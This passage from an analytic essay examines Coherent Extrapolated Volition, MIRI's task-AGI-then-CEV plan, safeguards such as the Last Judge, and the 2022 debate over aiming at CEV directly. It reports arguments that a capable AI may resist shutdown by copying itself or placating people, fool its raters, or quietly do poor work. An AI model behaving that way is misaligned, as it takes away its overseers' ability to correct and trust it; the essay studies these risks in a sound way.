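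The agreement is also meant to bind people who did not make it. In Yudkowsky's example, Alice, Bob and Carol make plans now, and Dennis and Evelyn will work on the AI later. Suppose Alice wants the AI to act on her own extrapolated volition and Bob wants it to act on his. To win over the other three, Alice has to persuade them that her extrapolated wishes are closer to theirs than Bob's are. But if they choose on that basis, they might as well ask for an AI that extrapolates everybody's volition. Yudkowsky calls this a Schelling point, an option that people can settle on because it stands out. A compromise between Alice's and Bob's values would work less well. In his analogy, two physicists whose figures for the mass of the electron differ by a factor of a million would both reject an AI that believed a number in between.

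Alice, Bob and Carol could then set up commitment mechanisms, or checks and balances, to keep Dennis and Evelyn working on CEV. Yudkowsky does not describe any, and they would be hard to design. Courts might be unable to enforce an agreement against a project that had just stopped every rival from building AGI. The project's members would also have less reason to keep the agreement than they had to make it, because they would no longer need outsiders' support and might have a better idea of what CEV would decide. It would also be hard to have the Task AGI enforce the agreement, because an AI that held its users to a promise against their will would not be corrigible.

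### Who would give the order

MIRI and its staff gave several answers to who would take the second step. On Arbital, the project that built the Task AGI goes on to build the CEV system. In its 2017 chain of steps, MIRI left the long-run decision to humanity as a whole, to be made after a stable period. Bensinger gave two more answers in 2022, while arguing with someone who wanted to aim at CEV directly. In one version of the plan, the people operating the Task AGI would first hold a long and serious debate with the rest of the world. He also thought whole-brain emulations, working simulations of particular human brains, could do most of the thinking at high speed.

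These answers are compatible, since emulated people could take part in a worldwide debate and the original project could then carry out the result. But they give the operators very different amounts of power. If the project keeps its earlier promise, it decides for everyone. If it consults the world first, it still controls the only AGI during the debate, and somebody has to decide when the debate is over. Neither MIRI nor Bensinger said who that would be.

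### Soares on leaving no fingerprints

The fullest account of the handover is *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (Soares, 2022). People often asked Soares whether a small group should really have so much control over the future. He replied that a healthy and competent worldwide collaboration would be better, but that he didn't think a single global project was attainable. The job would therefore fall to whoever happened to be able to prevent the catastrophe.

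But he also thought it morally imperative that this group not decide directly how the future goes. He asked readers to imagine that the Romans had locked in their morals 2,000 years ago. The group should first end the danger from AGI, then pass the question of what to do with the universe to "some healthy process" that allows for moral growth. He argued that making no lasting decisions while the danger continues, and not rushing into them afterward, can solve much of the problem.

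Soares was pessimistic about the first step and expected people to fail at alignment and die. He felt "pretty good" about the second, partly because science has a good record on hard problems when it has enough time. He thought alignment researchers had already made progress on how to hand over the decision, and that there were many good ways to do it. He also thought anyone able to solve alignment would have to be unusually competent and sane, and therefore more likely to give up their power. Most people would do worse by their own standards if they locked in their current morals, and he expected people capable of saving the world to realize this. All the serious alignment researchers he knew of were trying to avoid imposing their own views.

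The argument about competence is the weakest of these, because the people who solve alignment may not be in charge. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future* expected other groups to try to seize or steal the technology during development, and doubted that the "highly moral scientists" would make the final decisions. The commenter also pointed out that most groups who took power while promising to look after everyone had abused it horribly, and knew of nobody they would trust to give up absolute power. A government that believed the researchers could carry out such a plan would at least detain them.

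Soares's evidence about researchers' intentions does not resolve this, because it comes from people who had no such power when he wrote, and his argument holds only if they behave the same way once they have it. In 2017, MIRI made "trustworthy command" a condition for an adequate project. Soares gives reasons to hope that the condition will be met, but no way to check.

Haydn Belfield, who works on AI policy, questioned whether one group had to act at all. Commenting on the EA Forum copy, he proposed that governments agree on rules before anyone deploys such an AI. States would then control the AI when the time came to consider CEV, so they would make that decision too. Bensinger replied that no government was a major player in advanced AI research. He expected perhaps one to five years between the first AI that could match top scientists and the point where people could no longer keep up,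 which he thought was too little time to build new international institutions.

Belfield answered with the history of arms control. Britain proposed a convention on biological weapons in 1968 and countries signed it in 1972, while New START, a later nuclear treaty, took about two years. He concluded that countries can reach such agreements, including monitoring, in less than five years. But these figures leave out the time governments take to become interested. By Belfield's account, strategists had largely worked out the ideas behind nuclear deterrence by about 1960, twelve years before the 1972 nuclear agreement that he traced to them. He compared the state of AI in 2022 to early 1962, which on the same schedule would put a treaty in about 2032.

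### How firm the endpoint was

Soares avoided discussing CEV in the body of the essay. In his experience, many people hear a plan for handing over the decision as just another political opinion about the future, as if "some weird technologist green" had joined the blues, reds and oranges. He invited readers to work out what a small group with such power should do, and expected those who did best to reinvent ideas that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had had long before. He did discuss CEV in a footnote, where he guessed that running it on himself alone would give the same or nearly the same result as running it on all of humanity, because his extrapolated self would probably choose to run humanity's CEV.

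So he left CEV out because of how people react to it, not because he had given it up. But readers still disagreed about what Soares was recommending. One commenter on *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future* took him to mean that people should get through the dangerous period and then let humanity do its best, rather than choose a procedure now. Another thought he considered approaches like CEV good and, if he agreed with Arbital, wanted the AI to extrapolate all humans.

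Bensinger left the endpoint more open. The worldwide debate he described would cover which version of CEV is best and whether CEV is a good idea at all, so CEV would be only the leading candidate for the endpoint. Such a debate also conflicts with the role Yudkowsky gave CEV on Arbital, where people agree on it in advance so that whoever later controls the AI can't substitute something else. If the operators may reopen the question, they could use the debate as an excuse to abandon the promise.

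Soares and Bensinger were firmer about the endpoint they wanted, which was for people to choose a good process rather than a particular future, without the threat of extinction. CEV fits that description, but so would a long period of ordinary politics and philosophy. By 2023, Yudkowsky doubted that present-day humans should attempt CEV at all.

### A short reflection

In 2022 Bensinger described the stable period as the time between making sure that nobody can destroy the world with AGI and working out how to make the long-term future go very well. He compared it to the "long reflection", an idea from the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. In Ord's version, humanity first makes itself safe from every kind of existential catastrophe, then takes as long as it needs to decide what future to aim for before doing anything it can't undo.

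Both proposals separate survival from the choice of a final goal, so that people don't have to make that choice in a hurry. Ord and MacAskill were describing a task for civilization in general, but MIRI's plan requires some people to keep the world stable by controlling access to AGI. Those people have to remain competent and honest for as long as the period of stability lasts.

Soares cited Ord with approval but did not want delay for its own sake, so he preferred a short reflection if that would be enough. He thought the reflection might take very little calendar time if uploaded humans or aligned AI systems did much of the work. Bensinger thought the periods Ord and MacAskill mentioned were far too long, and that fast emulations could complete the whole reflection thoroughly in a few years. In his view, the main drawback of waiting was that stars burn their fuel and distant galaxies move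 out of reach. He was less worried that a few extra years of waiting would corrupt the operators.

Suppose the reflection takes 300 years of thought and the emulations run 100 times as fast as a biological brain, so they finish in three years. That greatly shortens the time in which a small group controls the world's only AGI, but everybody else has only three years to follow a debate that lasts three centuries for its participants. People who think at ordinary speed could approve or reject the conclusions but could hardly take part in reaching them, so the choice of whom to emulate would matter a great deal. A reflection that relies on aligned AI has a similar problem, because the AI would have to be trustworthy about moral questions before people had decided how to make it so.

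The time pressure would also be mild. Waiting another century would lose only a tiny fraction of the universe's resources, so Bensinger's reason for hurrying does not justify excluding most of humanity from the discussion. The danger that the operators will abuse their position is a better reason to hurry, though he gave it less weight.

### Stopping the machine without steering it

Once the reflection is over and people are ready to run CEV, they would have to decide whether to inspect the result. Yudkowsky described the conflict in 2004: inspecting it may tempt them to override it, but otherwise they may miss a fatal error. On Arbital he adds that looking could itself be dangerous, because a superintelligence's simulated future might contain things that can take control of a viewer's mind.

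One of Yudkowsky's safeguards is a stricter version of the Last Judge from the 2004 paper. The judge, a volunteer, answers 1 to proceed or 0 to stop. If the answer is 0, the programmers learn only that something was wrong, which keeps them from repeatedly adjusting the system to get the future they want. Yudkowsky suggests that the judge might sit in a room with explosives that go off when they answer 0, so that they can't tell anyone what they saw.

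This also means the programmers can't repair the machine properly. If the judge stops it because everyone in the predicted future is dead, they get only a 0, the same answer they would get if the judge disliked the music. The ancient Greeks could also choose a poor judge, since a Greek volunteer might answer 0 on seeing a future without glorious deaths in battle.

This bias makes the judge's approval less reliable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a definition of CEV has a 20% chance of a disastrous flaw, and that the judge would notice such a flaw three times out of four. If the judge always approves a good result, a definition that passes has about a 6% chance of being disastrous (5 in 85). If the judge also rejects half of the good results out of prejudice, the chance rises to about 11% (5 in 45), because fewer good definitions pass. These rejections also lead to more attempts, which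 give the programmers more chances to select a result they like.

Yudkowsky designed another check for what he calls the "selfish bastards" problem, the selfish majority that he had already worried about in 2004. If most people turned out to be like that even after extrapolation, the people sponsoring the AI would regret having built it. His solution is to let the contributors' own extrapolated volitions vote, in several steps:

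1. The AI extrapolates everyone on Earth. If an extrapolated person worries about being checked, the AI removes that worry, so that people don't change their answers to get past the check.
2. It extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contribution. They may only approve or reject the result for everyone.
3. If they approve, the AI acts on that result.
4. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out any part of a person's extrapolated reasoning that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power.
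5. The contributors' extrapolated volitions vote on this fallback. If they reject it too, the AI shuts down safely and people think again.

While the contributors vote, the AI also removes any thought that they might do better under the fallback or after a fresh start. Otherwise they might reject a tolerable future in the hope of a better one, and Yudkowsky wants them to reject only a future that is too horrible to allow.

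He chose the fallback partly for its poetic justice. If Alice would have acted against everyone else whenever she had the power, she can't consistently complain when others use their power to leave that part of her out.

Since no living person sees the result, this check does much more than the judge to keep present-day opinions out of the decision. But it offers less protection against technical failure, because the AI extrapolates the contributors with the same methods it uses for everyone else. If it has misunderstood what "know more" means, it may produce a terrible future and then wrongly predict that the contributors would approve. A human judge might catch that mistake because the judge's opinion does not depend on the AI's extrapolation. The contributors' vote is better suited to the case where the AI works perfectly and humanity turns out to be cruel.

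A project could use both checks, but moral hazard would return after a second rejection, because the machine would then be off and the actual contributors, with their present opinions, would decide what happens next. The vote also requires the AI to remove particular worries and strategies from simulated minds without changing anything else, which is at least as delicate as the extrapolation the vote is meant to check.

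### Whose wishes count

All these versions of CEV start with the people now alive, and Yudkowsky defends this choice on Arbital. He first explains why the AI shouldn't extrapolate all mammals. If people would come to care about animals after enough thought, their extrapolated volitions will protect animals anyway. If they wouldn't, including animals from the start could lock in a mistake. Extrapolated animals might also want very strange things, such as ruling over other animals and making them suffer.

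Yudkowsky saw that the same replies would let the project's contributors leave out the rest of humanity. They could say that if it is right to include everyone, their own extrapolated volitions will do so, and that if other people's wishes are horrible, they will be glad they left them out. He therefore relied on a political reason. Other people can support the project, allow it to continue or become angry about it, and nonhuman mammals can't. The dead can't protest either, so he would include the physicist Leo Szilard only if the extrapolated volitions of living people did.

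But he also wanted to include small children and isolated tribes who have never heard of AI, although they can't currently help or oppose the project. He appealed to fairness, saying that ignoring powerless living people seems like the act of a jerk. He added that their relatives might object and that excluding them would complicate the boundary. He therefore chose whom to include based on both power and fairness, which can lead to different answers.

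The Arbital commenter who objected to equal weights had pointed out this conflict. If the purpose is to stop people from fighting over AI, the natural rule is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to fight, which would favor the powerful. People who aim for fairness instead would disagree about what is fair. The commenter imagined becoming dictator of the world tomorrow and trying not to be a jerk about it. Dividing all resources equally would draw justified complaints, and so would leaving everything as it is.

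Superintelligence might create so much wealth that the weights hardly matter. The commenter accepted this for people who just want happy, normal lives, but many people also care about what happens in the rest of the world, where one person's gain can be another's loss. In such cases, Yudkowsky would count how strongly people feel. Most people would gain little from hurting animals after superintelligence arrives, so even a small group that strongly opposes the practice should be able to prevent it.

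He borrowed this idea from Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which delegates with limited influence can use more of it on the questions they care about most. But a negotiation also needs a default outcome if nobody agrees. In Bostrom's original proposal, a randomly chosen delegate then becomes dictator. Thomas Cederborg, whose objection led to Yudkowsky's 2023 warning, showed how dangerous this default is.

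Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else. The other 99% value a good future at +1, an empty one at 0 and hell at −100. If negotiation fails and a dictator is chosen at random, the 99% can expect 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01, which is slightly worse than an empty future. They would therefore give the 1% control of all the world's resources in exchange for a promise not to create hell. The rule gives the cruelest people nearly everything, even though it looks fair because everyone has the same chance of becoming dictator. Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator.

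### Whether extrapolation can be neutral

A commenter on *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* raised a broader objection. Soares had written that if researchers do the job correctly, it shouldn't matter who does it, because different starting points should lead to the same place. The commenter called this "literally false" because there are many ways to let values develop, and people can only choose among them using values they already have.

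The objection used a metaphor from the blogger Scott Alexander, who compared moral principles to train lines in the San Francisco area that share a track for a while and then separate. In ordinary life, different principles mostly recommend the same actions, so nobody has to know which one they are following. A superintelligence would take people far beyond the shared track, where there are several ways to continue and none is neutral.

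The commenter was mainly concerned with different ways of extrapolating the same people, so this argument doesn't depend on people having different values. Many of the results might be about equally good, like a favorite stew and an elaborate thirty-course meal. Others would be bad, for instance if the AI modeled how people react to extreme stimuli and then changed humanity to match. The commenter accepted that whoever picks the method influences the result, and thought this was fine as long as people admitted it.

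In *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, alignment researcher Charlie Steiner argues that there are no true values hidden in a person's head for an AI to find. Before it can infer any values, somebody has to decide which atoms count as part of the person, and what to do when the person says different things at different times.

A defender of Soares replied that "neutral" has two meanings. If it means free of values, then CEV is obviously not neutral, and Soares never said it was. He wanted the AI's operators not to favor their own present values over other people's, or over the values people would develop later. If "neutral" means not arbitrary from a human point of view, then nobody yet knows how many arbitrary choices CEV requires. The defender guessed that it requires few or none on the most serious questions. People might never agree on whether chocolate or vanilla ice cream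 is better, but they don't need to, and the defender expected much more agreement about slavery.

The defender also compared morality to chess, since two people can disagree about the rules and one of them can be wrong. The objector answered that a person who is unsure about the rules can look them up, but someone who is unsure whether they care about the suffering of fish can learn everything about fish and still be unsure.

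The reply is a good defense of what Soares meant, but a weaker one of his claim that it shouldn't matter who does the job. Another commenter predicted that their own CEV, their wife's, Joe Biden's and Vladimir Putin's would be quite different. A reader answered that it depends on what the AI extrapolates. If it builds a utopia for the kind of mind that all humans share, the differences between these four people don't affect the result. If it starts from each person's current values, they probably get different futures. The reader thought Yudkowsky had intended something closer to the first. But somebody has to choose between the two before the AI runs, and that choice could affect the outcome more than any of the weights.

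Soares's guess about his own CEV has a similar weakness. He wrote that it includes a concern for fairness, moral progress and humanity's freedom to choose its future. A commenter pointed out that these sound like the values he already has, even though nobody is supposed to know in advance where extrapolation will lead.

Another exchange under the essay concerned how the extrapolated people would treat each other. People develop their values partly by dealing with each other, and some of them threaten and bully. If the AI models these dealings realistically, some people may be bullied out of their views before the AI counts those views. One commenter proposed an extrapolation that prevents coercion, but the critic replied that any definition of coercion expresses values that somebody could reject. The commenter thought a long series of such improvements would lead to the correct theory, but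 admitted not having that theory.

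## The 2022 dispute over aiming at extrapolated volition directly

In 2022 Mitchell Porter, a LessWrong commenter long interested in CEV, disagreed with postponing it over open questions like these. He argued that researchers should answer them before anyone built an AGI, so that the first one could act on extrapolated volition from the start. Bensinger and Yudkowsky told him that this approach would make humanity's chances even worse.

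### Two targets, two reasons to fail

Yudkowsky described both targets that June in point 24 of *AGI Ruin*, which MIRI also hosts on its website. A Sovereign that acts on CEV wants exactly what people would want on reflection, so nobody needs to be able to stop it. A corrigible AGI doesn't want exactly what people want, but lets them stop it anyway. He thought people underestimate how hard alignment is because they switch between the two. When told that human values are too complicated to teach, they answer that an AI only has to obey, but when told that obedience is unstable, they answer that a well-made AI would want the right things. These answers rely on different designs, and developers have to make one of the designs work.

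He considered the Sovereign unworkable because developers would have to get too much right at once. The training data, the method of learning from it and the thing to be learned were all far out of reach for a first AGI. In 2004 he already thought it hopeless to write CEV as an ordinary program, and hoped to teach it to an AI instead. By 2022 he thought nobody could teach it on the first try either, because it was "too weird and complicated".

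Corrigibility is much simpler to describe, but Yudkowsky thought it conflicted with the rest of what a capable AI learns. He compared it to training an AI on arithmetic until it has learned the general rules, and then trying to teach it that 222 + 222 = 555. The developers could probably get that answer on problems like the ones in training. But the AI has many other ways to work out the sum, such as doubling 222 or adding 200 + 200 and 22 + 22, and they all give 444. When the same sum comes up inside an unfamiliar problem, the AI will probably follow the general rules instead of the exception.

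Accepting shutdown is a similar exception for an AI that is good at planning, because many separate lines of reasoning lead it to resist. Developers can train away the ones they see, but a more capable AI may find other ways to avoid shutdown, such as copying itself or keeping people too satisfied to reach for the switch. Yudkowsky thought this approach looked less unworkable than CEV, "but still lethally unworkable".

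The analogy is limited because an AI can care more about deferring to people than about its task without contradicting itself, as it would by accepting the false sum. Nayebi's proof describes such a deferential agent in a simple model. The analogy works better as a warning about training. If developers mostly reward an AI for getting things done, they strengthen the reasoning that deference has to override.

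Eight members of DeepMind's alignment team reviewed Yudkowsky's list, and *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* places point 24 among the four they disagreed with most. They mostly accepted that corrigibility goes against goal-directed reasoning, but thought developers might overcome this, especially by avoiding AIs that pursue their goals by whatever means work best. They also doubted that many researchers were confusing the two approaches. A later post, *DeepMind alignment team's strategy*, repeats that they don't consider corrigibility unsolvable. Some optimism is to be expected from people who had chosen to work on corrigible systems. But they were not working on Sovereigns, and their disagreement with Yudkowsky doesn't support starting with CEV.

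### Porter's case

Porter made his case in the comments under Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022), an essay about what would make an AGI project trustworthy. Yudkowsky had drafted it in 2017, and Bensinger published it on May 30, 2022, after MIRI staff had repeatedly failed to produce a revision they were happy with. Porter was surprised when Bensinger mentioned that Yudkowsky and Soares felt their past alignment research had failed. He would have said that the core of MIRI's strategy was still something like CEV, with its mathematical research as groundwork.

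Bensinger replied by quoting the 2017 list, and was more explicit than the list about the endpoint. He expected that if the long-run future went well, humanity would eventually build an AGI "that does something vaguely CEV-like". But he said that MIRI's research was not about CEV at all, and that almost all of the field's attention should go to the limited AI that had to come first. He added that Yudkowsky and Soares had not reviewed his comment.

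Porter asked how anyone could stop the whole world from building unsafe AGI during the stable period. Yudkowsky answered with a version of his usual example, in which the first AGI melts every computing cluster with more than four GPUs. Porter then objected to the whole strategy. As he understood it, MIRI wanted to design an AI that could take over the world without killing anyone, and to work out afterward what to do with the power.

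He proposed that researchers finish the theory of CEV before AGI arrives and spread it widely, so that whoever reaches AGI first already knows what to do. He admitted that both plans were utopian, because MIRI's relied on flawed people to control a superintelligence for a long time without a terrible mistake, and his relied on them to work out how to use one safely before it existed. He thought researchers were better suited to the theory, and he would leave "techno-military strategizing" to national security officials.

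Porter had two reasons to distrust the period between the first AGI and CEV. Destroying GPUs would not work forever, because people can do the same computation on other hardware. And anyone who used an AGI to stop all the others would become "a kind of world government" and be greatly tempted to use the AGI for other things. MIRI's plan would create that government before settling what should happen to the world, which was the question CEV was meant to answer. Porter thought this arrangement would be very unstable.

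Bensinger had suggested that CEV might take decades of experience with working AGI, and Porter called this just a guess. Porter expected AGI very soon and AI help with the theory, and concluded that people would finish it "relatively quickly, or not at all". Much of his optimism came from a proposal by June Ku, which he considered the best blueprint he had seen.

### June Ku's formal proposal

In Ku (2019), *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, a goal for a friendly superintelligence takes the form of a computer program. Ku, who had a background in academic philosophy, set the engineering aside by assuming unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world, including every adult human brain. The program then has to work out what all these people would want. It does so in four steps:

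1. **It finds how each person makes decisions.** The program looks for the beliefs, preferences and decision rules that best explain a brain. They have to match the brain's causal workings, describe its behavior compactly, and make the person as coherent and rational as the evidence allows.
2. **It works out what the person's thoughts are about.** The simplest thoughts refer to the person's own sensations. The program builds the rest from these, so that a thought about an apple might refer to whatever causes certain sights and tastes.
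3. **It extrapolates.** The program simulates every way the person might go on from here. A future version of the person counts for more if it is likely, if it has followed the person's own standards for changing their mind, and if it is still recognizably the same person. The program combines these versions into one utility function, a rule that says which outcomes the person would prefer.
4. **It combines everyone.** The program chooses a compromise between all these utility functions, which Ku's *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* describes as a kind of "center of gravity".

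The third step deals with a problem Yudkowsky had left open, which is how to tell a good argument from something like the glowing spiral. One of Yudkowsky's examples is a man who campaigns against green shoes. In one simulated future, the man sees how bitter he is toward people who wear them, decides by his own standards that bitterness is a bad reason for a law, and gives up the campaign. In another, he gives it up after a blow to the head. Ku's program gives the first future much more weight because the change followed from the man's own standards.

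A commenter asked how the program would recognize a distortion, since one person's bias may be another person's taste. Ku answered that the person's own standards decide. In the discussion of Ku's 2021 talk, *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, someone raised the harder case of the many people who compete for status in ways that make them want to freeze their moral views. Ku replied that the program would ignore such influences and follow only correct reasoning from each person's basic standards. That works if the wish to stop reflecting is a bias, but not if refusing to reconsider is one of the person's basic standards.

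The same commenter preferred an earlier proposal by Christiano to simulate whole people and let them do the thinking, because it depends less on a particular theory of metaethics. Ku thought this would preserve all their biases, and that the strange conditions might drive them subtly insane or gradually turn them into different people. Ku accepted that a theory built into an AI could be brittle, and suggested extra checks, such as having the AI show its work and solve unrelated philosophical problems.

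Nobody can run the program. According to Ku, only one part is strictly impossible to compute, and an approximation could replace it, but the rest might take a "super-duper exponentially exponential" amount of computing. About 42% of the procedures, generally the easier ones, had an automated test. Readers also found gaps, and one pointed out that the program ranked outcomes without measuring how much better one was than another, so it could not choose between a middling future and a coin toss between the best and the worst. Ku called this a "nice catch" and planned to have the program rank gambles as well.

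Ku nicknamed the design "AIXI for Friendliness", after AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal intelligence that also needs unlimited computing power. The comparison is fair. Ku defines an extrapolated wish much more exactly than Yudkowsky did in 2004, and Porter had good reason to value that precision. But builders would still need a version that runs on real computers and learns from ordinary evidence about people, and they would have to get an AI to pursue the result.

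*Formal alignment*, a later essay in the same spirit, explains the attraction of such work. According to the essay, once a goal is written out exactly, there is an objective answer to whether maximizing it would turn out well, whichever AI does the maximizing. This separates choosing a goal from building an AI that has it. Yudkowsky and Soares had long considered building the AI the larger problem, and Ku's program does little to solve it. In 2022, Porter himself saw nobody working to refine Ku's design.

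### Strawberries and values

Bensinger thought the word "align" obscured the main disagreement, so he distinguished two senses of it. Strawberry alignment is enough to have an AGI safely carry out one hard physical task, such as placing on a plate two strawberries "identical down to the cellular but not molecular level". CEV alignment is enough to have it safely carry out something like CEV. Copying a strawberry would take biotechnology far beyond what people have, but it wouldn't require the AI to judge how the future should go. He thought strawberry alignment was vastly easier than CEV alignment, and similar in kind and difficulty to what a pivotal act would require.

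He did think strawberry alignment would be more brittle, because it depends on people choosing exactly the right tasks and procedures. But he thought that if people knew how to do it, humanity would have "double-digit odds of surviving and flourishing".

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, suspected that he had the order backward. She argued that an agent's utility function is a natural concept that probably has a fairly short mathematical definition. "Put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects" has no such definition, because "undesirable" depends on so much of what people care about. Christiano had made a similar complaint about low impact.

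Yudkowsky replied that if people had a utility function and researchers knew what it was, nobody would need CEV. Developers would have to learn what people want among options nobody has faced, using data collected while the AI was too weak to be dangerous. They could not measure whether they had it right, because an AI can fool the people who rate its answers. He considered CEV "much, much, much more difficult" to train into an AI than corrigibility.

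Kosoy agreed that aiming at extrapolated volition directly was tricky but thought she had a way to do it. Her AI would look for the programs that the physical world was already running before anyone switched the AI on, including human minds, and infer people's goals from those. Nothing the AI later did to people could change the goals it inferred. This deals well with deception, but it assumes that a human mind is close enough to an agent with a utility function. That assumption may fail, because someone with circular preferences, like the person choosing pizza toppings in Yudkowsky's example, has no utility function for an AI to find.

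After this, Bensinger relied less on the claim that a limited task is simpler. He granted that corrigibility might turn out harder than CEV, but still didn't think anyone could have CEV running within a few months or years of learning to build AGI. Kosoy's plan was close to Porter's. She hoped to do most of the work earlier, by studying alignment in simplified settings and carrying the results over once AGI was possible. She acknowledged that the results might not carry over to deep learning, the method behind today's AI, unless researchers came to understand it much better.

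John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought even a limited AI would need a lot of information about human values, since its makers have to say which changes to the world matter. He also expected an AI with roughly the right values to accept some correction, because people want their AI to accept it. Bensinger suggested instead limiting what the AI thinks about, for example to structures smaller than 10 micrometers or to what happens inside five particular cubic feet of space.

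Wentworth answered that an AI that built nanotechnology in a one-meter cube and ignored everything outside it might heat its surroundings like a nuclear bomb. Bensinger then added that the AI should be only slightly smarter than people, that the cube might be in Antarctica, and that people should watch for heat and toxic waste. He argued that people could plan for such side effects because the AI would not be choosing them to get past anyone's defenses.

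This is a reasonable answer to Wentworth. The people who design the site still need to know what matters, but the AI doesn't, and people can list the dangers of a hot cube much more easily than they can define a good future. But the answer depends on controlling what an AI thinks about, and Bensinger said he didn't know what research would make that possible. He had a hunch that such control would take humanity at least 80% of the way to safety. If he was right, most of the difficulty of strawberry alignment lies in gaining that control.

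### Waiting and taking control

One of Bensinger's three replies to Porter's distrust of the interval was that nobody would have to wait. People could use a limited AI to remove the danger, then start on CEV and run it soon afterward if it turned out to be easy. The limited AI would only give them the option of taking longer. If Porter was right that the theory would be worked out quickly, he should expect the interval to be short.

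Bensinger also argued that Porter's plan would still involve taking over the world. A team that launches CEV immediately also takes control of everyone's future, and in his words "it's just taking less time to figure out which direction to go". A team with a limited AI could at least consult the rest of the world before doing anything permanent.

His last reply was that "taking over the world" suggests the wrong comparisons. Past conquerors fought over scarce things and did not act to prevent everyone's death. He argued that in this case there would be more than enough for everyone, and that the plan was meant to keep the operators' own values from counting for more than other people's. He accepted that the moral hazard was serious, whether a company, a government or a group of governments ran the AI, but he had heard no plausible plan that avoided such a step. He also rejected the idea that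 researchers should leave strategy to soldiers and officials, and argued that they should do whatever seems most likely to work, even if it isn't what people expect of scientists.

The point about control is correct, since starting a CEV system would be at least as large and irreversible an act as melting the world's GPUs. But the moral hazard lasts longer with a limited AI, because its operators keep giving it orders. They alone also decide how long to wait before starting CEV. If they come to enjoy their position, they can always say that CEV needs a few more years of study, and nobody outside will be able to check. Bensinger said he shared Porter's pessimism about any group inclined to give in to such temptations. His reply makes the choice of operators important without explaining how to choose them.

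Yudkowsky, blunter than Bensinger, had ruled out CEV for a first attempt at superintelligence and said there was "negative room" for "luxury targets" like it. He also expected strawberry alignment to be too hard for the people who would attempt it, and predicted that "we'll just die". He thought that even a miracle that let them succeed at strawberry alignment would not be enough for CEV.

### The choice as an inequality

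Suppose *T* is the chance that developers align a task AI and use it to end the danger. *H* is the chance that the interval then holds, meaning that nobody else builds a dangerous AGI and the operators don't abuse their power. *L* is the chance that CEV succeeds later, after such an interval, and *N* is the chance of getting CEV right now, with the first AGI. Starting with a task is more likely to end in a successful CEV if

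*T* × *H* × *L* > *N*

Suppose *T* is 10%, *H* 50%, *L* 60% and *N* 1%, all invented numbers. The left side is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 3%, so starting with a task is three times as likely to succeed. The interval doesn't have to be very safe, because with the other numbers unchanged, *H* could fall to about 17% before the two plans were equally likely to succeed.

Porter mainly disputed *H* and *N*. If the interval holds only 10% of the time, and if Ku's work and help from AI raise *N* to 2%, the left side falls to 0.6% and aiming at CEV immediately is more than three times as likely to succeed. Kosoy and Wentworth questioned whether *T* is really much larger than *N*. Bensinger thought that *T* was much larger, and that experience with working AGI would also make *L* much larger than *N*. Yudkowsky thought *T* was small and *N* was close to zero, so he could expect both plans to fail and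 still consider Porter's much worse.

Bensinger gave double-digit odds, meaning at least 10%, that everything else would go right once people know how to do strawberry alignment. As a rough check, at exactly 10%, starting with strawberry alignment is the better plan only if it is more than ten times as likely to succeed as aiming at CEV directly. He called it "vastly easier", which probably covers a factor of ten, but a moderate advantage would not be enough at those odds.

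His point that waiting is optional affects both *H* and *L*. A longer interval gives people more time to get CEV right, but also more time for something else to go wrong. If the interval has a 5% chance of breaking down each year, it has about an 86% chance of lasting three years and a 36% chance of lasting twenty. If CEV needs the decades that Bensinger first mentioned, and fast emulations don't shorten them, Porter's worry about a small group in power becomes much more serious.

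*N* is also a product of several chances. For Porter's plan to work, researchers have to finish the theory in time, the first builders have to choose to use it, and their AI has to end up with the goal that the theory describes. If these chances are 40%, 50% and 5%, *N* is 1%. Doubling the chance of finishing the theory raises *N* only to 2%. Porter spoke mostly about the theory, while Yudkowsky was at least as pessimistic about getting the goal into the AI as about the theory.

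Some researchers were far more hopeful. *The Plan*, one researcher's statement of priorities, proposes to clear up the field's confusion about agency and then build an AI that learns human values and acts on them. It gives this a better than 50% chance of working in time, with AGI perhaps 10 to 15 years away. If *N* were 50%, starting with a task would be the better choice only if *T*, *H* and *L* averaged about 80%. Hardly anyone in the 2022 discussion would have put *T* that high, so a reader who accepts the 50% estimate for *N* should side with Porter.

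The inequality counts only successes, but some failures are much worse than others. Bensinger thought that a rushed CEV that was 95% correct carried a larger risk of suffering on an enormous scale than a limited AI that was 95% correct. Kosoy asked how that would happen. She could imagine an AI that learns that people don't want to die and preserves them forever without any sensation, but she thought such outcomes unlikely. Bensinger explained that the chance he meant was small but still terrifying. Wentworth pointed out that an AI whose estimate of human values is off by 5% everywhere might do quite well, while one that is badly wrong in 5% of situations could be a disaster. An AI that models people's wishes in detail can go wrong in ways that matter a great deal to them, which is another reason to prefer the limited task when the two sides of the inequality are close.

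It also leaves out a possibility that another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, considered the most likely way for people to survive if AGI came soon. The first AGI might grow out of a language model and behave like a strange and extremely intelligent person. It would not reliably follow instructions, and it would be aligned only in the way that individual people are. The leading systems of 2026 are agents built on language models, so Nesov's guess is closer to how AI has developed than either target Porter and Bensinger were comparing.

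### Help from AI

Porter argued in 2022 that AI would soon contribute to discussions like theirs. Bensinger agreed that AI could speed up the theoretical work, which was why he spoke of decades or centuries of thought instead of thousands of years. But he thought people would first have to align the AI well enough to trust what it told them. They could then use it to improve their methods, trust a slightly more capable AI, and continue in small steps. He was not encouraged by unaligned systems "generating plausible-sounding arguments about how to do CEV".

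Since 2022, AI has become extremely good at theoretical work whose answers people can check, and it can write mathematical proofs that a computer verifies. This makes Porter's hope that AI would speed up technical work on CEV much more realistic than it may have looked then.

AI could probably find errors in Ku's program like the one about gambles, prove what the program would do in simple cases, and look for approximations that use less computing power. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that Ku's third step describes what people would really want, because that depends on whether Ku has the right idea of a person's own standards. People would have to judge this by argument, and a capable AI can produce persuasive arguments for a wrong answer. It might also do poor work on such a question without saying so, which people would find hard to notice.

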